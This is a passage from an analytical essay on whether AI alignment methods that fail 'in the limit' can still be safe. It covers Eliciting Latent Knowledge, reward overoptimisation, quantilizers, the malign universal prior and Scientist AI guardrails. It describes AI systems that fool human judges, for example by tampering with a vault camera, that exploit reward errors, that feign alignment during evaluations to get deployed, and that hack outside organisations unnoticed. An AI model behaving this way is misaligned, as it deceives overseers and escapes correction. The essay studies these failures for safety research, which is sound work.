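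This part of the argument is weaker than the first theorem. If the minus signs add ten bits, Solomonoff induction gives the negated explanation only 1/1,024 of the original's weight. Armstrong and Mindermann disregard such small differences because the choice of programming language can reverse them. Their argument also requires the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the simplest one, which they offer as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate, that cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple method of separating wants from mistakes. This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a much shorter one would explain the same behaviour. If people's behaviour really does come from their wants and biases, the sensible explanation could be the simplest one available despite its length.

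The first theorem, which doesn't depend on the conjecture, shows that behaviour alone cannot identify what people want. The remedy is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that an irrelevant number should not affect the price someone pays. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Boltzmann rationality is a very strong one, and with it Skalse and colleagues could recover nearly everything. But people are not Boltzmann-rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the wrong model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

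### The human simulator

An AI system may have information showing that a judge has made a mistake, so a developer could try asking the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with a story about an AI system that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the system correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, its internal calculations must reflect the tampering in some way.

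The developer therefore trains a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's calculations. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training examples might come from a vault run by a much weaker AI. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these examples. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's calculations into human terms, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people.

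More examples of this kind cannot separate the two reporters if the labels are perfect, because both get every example right. Labelling errors make the wrong reporter fit the data better. If people mislabel one example in 1,000, the direct translator's answers will differ from about 1,000 labels in a million, whereas an accurate human simulator will reproduce the mistakes and match every label.

This counterexample does not prove that the training strategy fails. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find with perfect labels, but they reject the strategy because they want one that works in the worst case. They test ideas by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" describe a plausible situation in which it fails. In this example, they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables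 linked by probabilities. They accept that a real AI system would be messier, but see no reason why that would make an honest reporter easier to train.

Adding cameras would give people a better view. Christiano and colleagues think this would be sensible but don't want to rely on it, since a more sophisticated plan might fool all of the cameras. Another option is to keep the same data but make training favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters for more variable answers, such as answers that are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's calculations. The counterexample is a reporter that uses those calculations as random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video, so its answers vary without reporting the predictor's knowledge.

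In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or learn why the problem is hard. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024.

### Two recent lower bounds

Two newer results look similar but leave different resources limited. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation. A group of N people and AI systems must reach approximate agreement about M objectives, with their estimates of each objective differing by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits on the order of

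M · N² · log(1/ε)

This bound holds even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. The bound can be small. Ignoring constants, ten participants who want to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 1% need about 664,000 bits, or 83 kilobytes. But the amount of communication required becomes impractical if the number of objectives is enormous, for instance if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. For a narrower class of conversations, in which each message can shift beliefs only gradually, the bound also grows with the number of states. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30.

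Extra computing power cannot remove this need for communication. Nayebi also proves that the participants will reach agreement after a finite number of messages, so alignment in this sense passes the limit test when communication is unlimited. The theorem is about how much communication agreement requires.

In a separate result, participants with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ by an amount ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to notice, or about a billion samples for an event with a one-in-a-billion probability. Nayebi concludes that in large environments reward hacking, where a system exploits errors in its reward, is "globally inevitable". The proof supports this only for a limited number of samples, since unlimited sampling would eventually cover the rare cases. He advises agreeing on a few objectives and concentrating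 on the situations that matter most for safety. In follow-up work, he proposes a small set of objectives for corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, claims a limit that more data cannot remove. His model treats human feedback as a channel that can carry only C bits about what a person wants. Suppose there are M equally likely things they might want, and the system fails completely if it picks the wrong one. Its error rate is then at least

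1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

or zero if that is negative. If there are 1,024 possibilities and the feedback carries four bits, the error rate is at least 50%. If there are about a million, it is at least 75%. The number of labelled examples doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome the limit.

That conclusion depends on what the extra labels are about. In Cao's model, the system faces a new target each time and receives one limited signal about it. Labels from other cases can help it learn to interpret the signal, but they can't supply information missing from the signal. If what the person wants stays the same and the system can ask again, three answers with four bits of new information each would provide 12 bits, and the lower bound would fall to zero. The theorem therefore applies when a system must act on one brief instruction and can't keep asking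 questions. Cao similarly recommends measuring how much information feedback can carry and increasing that amount for complex tasks.

### What these theorems rule out

A developer could reply that each of these theorems shows a problem with a set of assumptions, not with a working method. That is logically correct. The relaxation argument would require a result that covers every possible way of learning what people want, but each of these theorems fixes the type of data, and most also fix how the learner interprets it.

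In the two-policy example, changing the type of data can change which policy the developer chooses. Suppose the developer pays experts to inspect some runs fully, which exposes every hidden failure. If the experts inspect 200 runs of each policy and the developer uses only those results, the developer will choose A about 98% of the time. Without inspections, the developer would favor B however much data they collected. But carelessly mixing inspected and uninspected runs can undo this improvement. If the experts inspect a random share q of all runs and the judge takes the rest at face value, B's score approaches 1 − 0.5q, so B keeps winning until the experts inspect more than 80% of runs.

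A developer who knew only that RLHF was choosing bad policies might have bought more comparisons. The theorem shows why that would waste money and what to buy instead. This is the best argument for the limit test. Some attempts to change the assumptions have also helped. The corrected version of RLHF worked in most of the small cases, and the critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments helped some judges spot wrong solutions. Neither result shows that a judge can keep detecting a system's failures as the system learns to hide them better.

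The theorems also differ in how strongly they predict failure. In the two-policy example, and in the vault example with mislabelled data, the data favour the wrong answer, so a learner that fits them perfectly will fail. In the other cases, the data are compatible with both right and wrong answers, and the result depends on which ones training tends to find. Neural networks might usually find the right one, in which case the method would work in practice despite failing the test. Its developer would still be relying on a tendency that the data neither created nor confirmed.

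### Evidence from trained models

There is some evidence that training follows the theory in very simple environments. Lang and colleagues trained agents in two simulated software installations, varying how suspicious the judge was and the size of the penalty for hiding errors or producing long logs. The theory predicts exactly when an agent should switch strategies. The agents' behaviour matched the predictions perfectly in the first environment and in all but four settings in the second. But these agents chose among only a few actions, and the judge was a formula.

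For language models, Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, by Wen et al. and Denison et al., as detailed evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when the people giving feedback have a limited view or limited time. These papers show that trained models can fail in the way the theorem describes, but not that the cause is a flaw that would remain with unlimited data. A model might also mislead people because it had too little training, or because it learned to do so from the text it was first trained on.

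A more direct test would keep the judge's view fixed and increase the amount of feedback, say from 1,000 comparisons to a million, while better-informed experts measured how often the model actually succeeded. If the failure proved for unlimited data also occurs in practice, the gap between apparent and actual success should persist or widen. If the gap closes, the theorem does not describe training at that scale. A second experiment would hold the number of comparisons fixed and show the judge more of each run, which should make hidden failures rarer. If it doesn't, something other than the judge's limited view is probably causing them.

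The human simulator needs a different test. Researchers could train a reporter on easy questions, then ask it harder ones that they can answer but the people who labelled the training data could not. A direct translator would give the true answers, while a human simulator would make the mistakes those people would have made. If reporters of many sizes gave true answers, and kept doing so with more training, that would be good evidence that neural networks tend to learn the direct translator. The test would still not cover questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones the reporter is meant for.

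## Whether a method that fails in the limit can still be safe in use

The developer in the two-policy example can't solve the problem by collecting less data. The judge sees only the screen, so every comparison, including the earliest, favours the policy that hides its errors. Other methods work well with a modest amount of some resource and fail only when it grows. Failure in the limit doesn't by itself show that these methods are fundamentally broken, because a developer may be able to stop adding the resource before they fail.

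### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimised a language model's answers against these imperfect proxies.

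One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how much optimisation this involves, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original distribution. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

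If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and the original model's average reward counts as zero. Here is the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
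| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues tested the formula only up to n = 60,000, so the last row is an extrapolation. Within that range, the benefit falls slowly once n passes the optimum. A developer who samples ten times too many answers, 1,470 instead of 147, still gets 94% of the maximum benefit.

Reinforcement learning leaves less room for error. Its curve was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak, whatever α and β are. Gao and colleagues also found that without a penalty on KL divergence, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If both patterns continued that far, a developer who trained for about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would lose the entire gain. Adding the penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping early.

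These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

### Why the relaxation argument does not apply

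The relaxation argument does not count against best-of-147, because a developer with an unlimited computer could still sample 147 answers and get a reward of 1. Best-of-24-million is a different method that chooses different answers, so its failure is not evidence against best-of-147. When a method is safe because it limits how much it optimises, optimising more turns it into a different method.

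A critic of best-of-147 therefore has to show that developers won't find the right stopping point or won't stay there. Finding it requires some measure of the true reward, because in the experiments the proxy score kept rising as the true reward fell. A developer could pay experts to grade a sample of answers at each value of n and stop when their grades level off. This is a reasonable plan for a chatbot that answers questions experts understand, but it doesn't work if nobody can grade the answers.

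### When the data grow as well

"Unlimited resources" can also mean more than one thing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the original model is at most

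σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because the best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so N is at most about 2pM. With p = 1% and M = 300,000, the gain is at most 4.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data raises the limit to only 5.2.

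Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They recommend setting K roughly equal to ln(pM). For best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so the number of answers a developer can usefully sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

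Under this rule, best-of-n sampling passes one version of the limit test and fails another. If n grows without limit while the data stay fixed, the gain stops growing and the true reward may fall. If the data grow in proportion to n, the gain keeps increasing indefinitely, though very slowly. So a critic who says the method fails with unlimited resources has to specify which resources grow and how fast.

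The effect of extra computing power also depends on how the developer uses it. *The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post arguing that safety methods should improve as computing power grows, cites Gao and colleagues' finding that proxy and true rewards diverge less when the reward model is larger. Extra computing power can therefore improve the proxy or make optimisation more likely to exploit its mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which developers reduced overoptimisation by scoring uncertain answers cautiously or combining several reward models.

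### Optimisers that can cause disasters

Aouad and colleagues' model has no disasters. An answer missing from the data is average, so choosing it wastes an opportunity but does no special harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that could do far worse. It knows its environment perfectly and chooses the plan whose outcomes score best on a fixed proxy.

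Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing, such as a robot with an untrained network, which would probably just fall over. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would be much more dangerous because it might rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, which lies between the results of these two robots. They prove that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

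D(V ‖ v) / a

bits of information about what people really want. Here v is slightly above the average value that an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The number a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest.

With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a equal to one in a billion, the proxy needs about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers could easily store that much, though they might struggle to collect it. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive because they think specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some are unattainable. This is a guess that the theorem does not settle. The theorem assumes that learning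 the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, supports limited optimisation. Under mild conditions, for any amount of information greater than zero, some proxy containing no more than that amount leads to better results than the baseline if the agent optimises it gently enough. If the information falls short of the requirement above, the same proxy leads to catastrophe when a perfectly capable agent maximises it. The theorem therefore allows for a method that is useful in practice but catastrophic in the limit. However, it proves only that a suitable level of optimisation exists, without providing a way to find it, and the improvement might be tiny.

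### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a design for limited optimisation with an explicit bound on harm. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human worker might take in the same situation, ranks them by estimated usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1%, it picks one of the best 1% of ordinary actions, weighted by how often a person would take them.

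The bound follows directly. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm done by action a, then

E[c | quantilizer] ≤ E[c | ordinary actions] / q

The developer does not need to know which actions are harmful. Suppose an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in 10,000 with q = 1%, and at most one in 100 with q = 0.01%. Once q falls to one in a million, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer approaches always taking the action with the highest estimated usefulness, and that estimate may be high only because it is wrong.

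Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so the chance of choosing one is at most n times the chance that the original model produces one. With n = 147 and a baseline risk of one in a million, the risk is at most about 0.015%. With n = 24 million, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound is weakest where people most want help from AI. Suppose a research task needs an idea that ordinary scientists would come up with once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer can find it reliably only if q is about one in a billion, and the guarantee is then useful only if the ordinary risk is much lower than that. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a quantilizer with q = 10% chooses ten steps in a row separately, it can make a particular harmful sequence 10^10 times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour.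 In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a researcher who had proposed applying quantilizers repeatedly wrote that they had begun to suspect quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

None of this makes a quantilizer with q = 1% unsafe. A developer who can estimate the ordinary risk also knows how low q can go before the bound is too weak to be useful. They can therefore set q before seeing any failures, unlike someone choosing n from a reward curve. The limit shows that lowering q would weaken the bound.

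### The malign universal prior

Some failures might occur only in idealised systems. Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs that Solomonoff induction favours would be dangerous.

A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws. Some such universes might contain intelligent beings who realise that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. These beings could make an easily located part of their universe display a sequence that matches the predictor's data, then change the sequence at a crucial moment to produce a false prediction that benefits them.

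One of the predictor's hypotheses is a program that simulates this universe and reads out the sequence. It fits the data perfectly until the crucial moment, so earlier data can't rule it out. If it is 20 bits shorter than the honest program, it has about a million times the weight and determines the prediction. This problem is known as the malign universal prior. The program might be shorter because an honest program has to specify which of the many data streams in our universe to predict, whereas the beings can work out which ones matter. But this is speculation, and nobody has calculated the two lengths. A false prediction would eliminate the program that made it, but by then the harm might be permanent.

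No real predictor could simulate universes for billions of years to produce one prediction. Commenting on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell said it was unclear how much to worry about such problems, since nobody expects to use Solomonoff induction. He suspected the key issue was whether they would arise from scaling up any algorithm or were specific to Solomonoff induction.

One way to investigate is to change the algorithm and see whether the problem remains. For example, a designer could penalise programs for running time, much as BoMAI penalises them for using memory. That would favour models that predict the data by shortcuts over models that simulate a universe, but it might also make the predictions less accurate.

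Something similar could happen without simulated universes. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about rejoining the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano worries about an AI system that wants to be deployed as widely as possible. It would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, so training would reward its ambition instead of correcting it. Like the simulated beings, this system would fit all the available data for reasons of its own. If training produces such systems, the problem isn't limited to Solomonoff induction. But evidence that it does would have to come from trained models, because the argument about simulated universes doesn't show how often training produces such systems.

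### Whether methods will stay within their limits

Defenders of the limit test can accept that a method is safe while optimisation is weak but object that optimisation won't stay weak. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, makes this case in *Robustness to Scale*. He thought AI was early on a curve of rapidly growing capabilities, so the scaled-up version of a proposal would probably be built, perhaps soon after the original. He becomes very worried about a proposal that doesn't seem strongly robust to scale, and he suggests checking for this robustness by imagining that the AI system actually maximises whatever it is optimising for.

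That check covers only what Garrabrant calls scaling up. He also wants a system to fail gracefully when it is less capable than its designers expected. For example, an AI system might choose actions by predicting what a series of people would approve of, each reviewing the previous person's conclusions. With perfect predictions, it would take only actions those people would approve of. But if each prediction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 predictions has only a 37% chance of containing no errors. An asymptotic guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it applies only when the predictions are good enough.

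The third requirement is that safety should not depend on two parts of a system being equally capable. If one part suggests plans and another checks them, a much stronger planner may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power can hide this danger because it assumes both sides are perfect.

Garrabrant wrote that he wanted to communicate the concept of robustness to scale, not persuade people to adopt it as a rule. He conceded that it is very difficult to achieve, so people may have to rely on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far.

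Garrabrant does not mention competition, but it could make that care harder to sustain, especially when the danger is a rare disaster rather than a gradual decline that customers can see. If sampling too many answers makes a chatbot visibly worse, its developer will lose customers and has good reason to stop near the peak. With a quantilizer, however, lowering q from 1% to 0.01% may make almost every answer more useful while raising the largest possible risk of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A company that did this could gain customers for years before anything went wrong, and its rivals would be under pressure to follow.

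Some researchers apply a version of this standard to their own work. ARC is trying to find explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, and Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as the training process.

### Relying on later systems for help

A method that fails at some level of capability could still be good enough if people replace it before AI systems reach that level. Suppose today's methods can align a system that is good at alignment research. That system could help develop methods for aligning the next system, and so on. Each method would have to work only for as long as people use it, rather than in the limit.

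In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an AI Impacts interview, Shah said he was optimistic partly because people can correct AI systems as they go if AI improves gradually. He said the systems would probably fail in ways that don't cause extinction before they fail in ways that do, and people would presumably learn from the earlier failures. He expected several people to disagree with that last point and predict that developers would patch over a failure and redeploy the system.

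For this plan to work, each method has to keep working until its replacement is ready, and developers need to know how capable their current system is. Small risks also accumulate over repeated handovers. If each handover has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is only about 60%. The odds might be better if later systems could detect and repair earlier mistakes, or worse if a misaligned system passed its goals on to its successor.

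The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that people cannot rely on fixing problems as they appear when most of the danger comes from a huge number of rare ones. In one example, a self-driving car has 100 subsystems, and failures result from unusual interactions among six of them. There are about 1.2 billion possible groups of six, so engineers could work for years and fix only a tiny fraction. A commenter replied that such failures may be numerous without being likely. Real self-driving cars often fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

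Another commenter thought that rare mistakes, even fatal ones, would probably not cause an existential catastrophe, because an AI system would have to be trying to cause one and be very good at generalising to new situations. The commenter expected a system that good at generalising to handle rare cases well too, but recognised that it might generalise its abilities without generalising what people wanted from it.

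The post's author replied that alignment would still be hard with infinite data and compute, but saw a strong chance that good general prediction would be enough at realistic scales. But nobody could predict when it would stop being enough, only that it would fail once data and compute passed some unknown threshold.

The commenter basically agreed, but concluded only that nobody yet knows enough to count on alignment happening by default, and that the stakes are high enough to justify research on it. The commenter did not treat the argument as a forecast of disaster. This seems the right way to read a failure in the limit when nobody knows where it begins. Such a failure removes one reason for trusting the method at higher levels of capability, but developers can't infer from it how likely the method is to fail at the level they plan to use.

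### How far current methods will scale

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Replying to a commenter who objected that current systems are already misaligned, he said a method breaks down when people can no longer use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. By this definition, a method that keeps a system safe only by making it much less useful than its rivals has also broken down. The standard is still finite, because it only requires methods to work until AI is broadly superhuman.

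The commenter thought that none of the alignment methods companies actually use had a real chance of scaling further. They saw these methods as mostly ordinary reinforcement learning with some adjustment of the rewards, and said that recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at similar rates in different companies' models even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. They also pointed out that companies had supervised frontier models so little that the models hacked outside organisations and nobody noticed for weeks. Christiano replied that he counted adjusting reinforcement learning environments and using models to monitor other models as existing methods, and that he thought companies could push such methods much harder than they do now. The incidents show that companies supervise models badly, but they don't show how well the same methods would work with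 more effort.

Christiano is less hopeful about leaving the problem to later AI systems. If existing methods break down, he expects people to have months or years to find new ones, but he expects that period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up much of their attention. AI systems may speed up many kinds of work but still produce research that looks good without being sound. Even when they find a solution, people may not understand it quickly enough to trust it.

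He also doubts that watching current methods fail would teach researchers how to fix them. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government would be doing much the same thing as one that hacks Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a reward. Developers could therefore see many small failures and learn little they don't already know. This challenges Shah's hope, though small failures might still persuade companies to spend more on existing methods.

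In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI. Christiano thinks takeover could still happen in these cases because developers don't use those methods well enough, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

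## Whether a guarantee can be extended from the limit to every stage of training

Critics of asymptotic guarantees object that people will use a system before it has converged. One way to answer this objection is to prove a bound that holds at every stage of training, or after a stated number of tests. The most ambitious attempt to do this is for Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own.

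### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. It would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

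Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power makes training more likely to come close to it. Based on this asymptotic guarantee, Bengio and colleagues claimed that Scientist AI would become safer as computing power grows, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. But an objective can have a single best solution that training never finds, and the guarantee doesn't cover how a system might behave before training gets close to that solution.

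In the 2026 paper on a "disinterested" predictor, Bengio and colleagues try to fill this gap. In their version of the design, they first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If a website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. The predictor has to separately estimate the probability that the claim is true. A system trained to continue the original text might also learn to imitate the goals and deceptions of its writers.

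Training then moves the predictor Q towards P_n, the Bayesian posterior given the n records in the dataset. An objective J(Q) measures the remaining distance and equals zero only when Q matches P_n. Training uses only this fixed set of records, so it does not reward the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. By contrast, a forecaster who earns a bonus for each correct forecast could profit by making the forecasts come true.

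Finally, a guardrail checks each answer before release. Developers choose a harmful event H, and the system uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise of about 0.69 doubles the odds. If the estimated rise reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates, it would approve dangerous answers from a predictor that consistently underestimates harm.

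### The limit result

For readers who reject the stronger assumptions later in the paper, Bengio and colleagues offer a limit result as a fallback. Let a_H(Q) be the amount by which the log-odds of H rise over a whole deployment if people use the guarded predictor instead of a system that never answers. Let A_safe be the largest rise the developers will accept. Then, as training time t grows,

lim a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe

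The equality depends on training converging to the posterior, which the paper assumes. The paper also assumes the inequality, which requires a guardrail based on the ideal posterior to be good enough over the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by just under that amount. If the effects add up, the total rise is almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million event would then have about a 2% chance of happening. If the number of releases is limited, developers can divide the acceptable total among them. To keep the total rise below 0.69 over 1,000 answers, they would need to set α at about 0.0007. They would also have to show that the effects add up in this way.

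### A bound at every training step

Even if the limit is safe, training might pass through dangerous predictors. The paper's main theorem therefore bounds the probability that the predictor is dangerous at any given step, where "dangerous" means that a_H(Q) exceeds A_safe.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J(Q), so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. It then uses two quantities:

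- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers choose a predictor's starting weights at random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band.

After t steps, the share of dangerous predictors in every band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so

P(the predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

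Training can move predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones without affecting the bound. C_bad increases only if training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones with about the same loss.

If R_shell is 10^(−12) and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is 10^12, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. They also describe the theorem as algebraic once C_bad has a limit. For example, suppose every trained predictor ends up in one band, where the dangerous share was 10^(−12) at the start and is 10^(−3) after training. C_bad is then at least 10^9, but a developer can't know this without already knowing the 10^(−3) that the theorem was supposed to bound. The theorem replaces an unknown time of convergence with two unknown constants,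 which is progress only if there are good reasons to think that both are small enough.

The bound also applies to each step separately, so if it is one in a billion per step, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor at some point in a million steps could be as high as one in 1,000. This matters if developers use many intermediate versions, or if a dangerous predictor could do harm during training.

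### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument that R_shell is small applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 initially healthy users. To allow this, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

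The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration. But the figure is so small mainly because it assumes that errors are independent. One mistaken belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million held that belief, R_shell would be at least about 10^(−6). An unintended optimiser hidden inside the network could also coordinate many errors through a single mechanism. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors would still be rare, whatever caused it. That may be true, but multiplying the probabilities of the individual errors doesn't show how rare the pattern would be.

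Such a pattern may barely affect the training loss. The design requires safety questions to have some minimum weight in training. If that weight is 1%, spread evenly over a billion questions, then 10,000 of them carry only a ten-millionth of the total training weight. A predictor that makes dangerous errors on those 10,000 could therefore have almost the same loss as a harmless one.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Suppose a predictor in some band can differ from the posterior in 10,000 directions, of which 100 matter for H. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 directions account for 1% of the squared error on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 5%, the paper's formula limits the share of dangerous predictors to about 10^(−90). But if they accounted for 4% on average, the limit would be much weaker, at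 0.24%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

It also matters that the design trains the predictor from random weights, not from an existing language model. Training from random weights is expensive, but a language model trained on human text may already have learned to imitate people's goals. A developer who started from one to save money could not assume that R_shell was as small as it would be for a random network.

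### Whether training might favour them anyway

The argument that C_bad is small depends on the predictor not being rewarded for the consequences of its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues formalise this with a symmetry condition, which they illustrate with a marker that moves left or right along a line. In this example, any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. If the predictor announces a 70% chance of a step to the right, the true chance becomes 70%. The predictor could therefore steer the marker while staying accurate.

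The predictor could bring the marker to position 5 from either side by announcing a 75% chance of moving right whenever the marker is left of 5, and a 25% chance whenever it is right of 5. The symmetry condition requires opposite forecasts in mirror-image positions, so a forecast of 75% at position 2 must go with one of 25% at position −2. Steering to 5 requires 75% at both, which violates the condition. Steering to 0 is still possible, because 0 is its own mirror image.

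The paper allows some predictors to violate this condition during training, as long as the training process treats mirror-image predictors alike. It acknowledges that this is hard to test. Such a process could still favour steering in general if it favoured steering to 5 and to −5 equally. If there were 1,000 equivalent targets and one was harmful, symmetry could limit that target's share to one in 1,000. The protection therefore depends on how many equivalent alternatives a harmful outcome has, which the paper does not analyse.

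Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident. Suppose it tends to find predictors whose loss barely changes when their weights change slightly. If one predictor in a million has this property, but every dangerous predictor has it, training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors by a million without rewarding harm. If R_shell were 10^(−12), the bound would rise to one in a million. A second, independent property with the same effect would raise it to 100%.

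Bengio and colleagues combine these considerations in a more detailed bound for each band:

share of dangerous predictors ≤ exp(K + K_μ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the properties that influence training pick out dangerous predictors, and K_μ measures how far random initialisation is from an even spread over the band. N is the number of error patterns that could cause H. The last term, dΨ, is the rarity that comes from the geometry, about 206 in the 10,000-direction example. If the other three terms add up to 150, the bound is below 10^(−24), but if they reach 206, the bound is uninformative. The paper predicts that these three terms will grow with the number of errors that a harm requires, rather than with the much larger number of possible errors, but it gives no measured values for any of them.

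As a further defence, the system must explain its reasoning on difficult questions by writing down the intermediate statements it relies on, and training adjusts the probability of each one. A hidden agenda should then either appear in the explanation or make the stated probabilities inconsistent. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold beliefs it never puts into words, so the human simulator problem is only partly solved.

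### Harms outside the theorem

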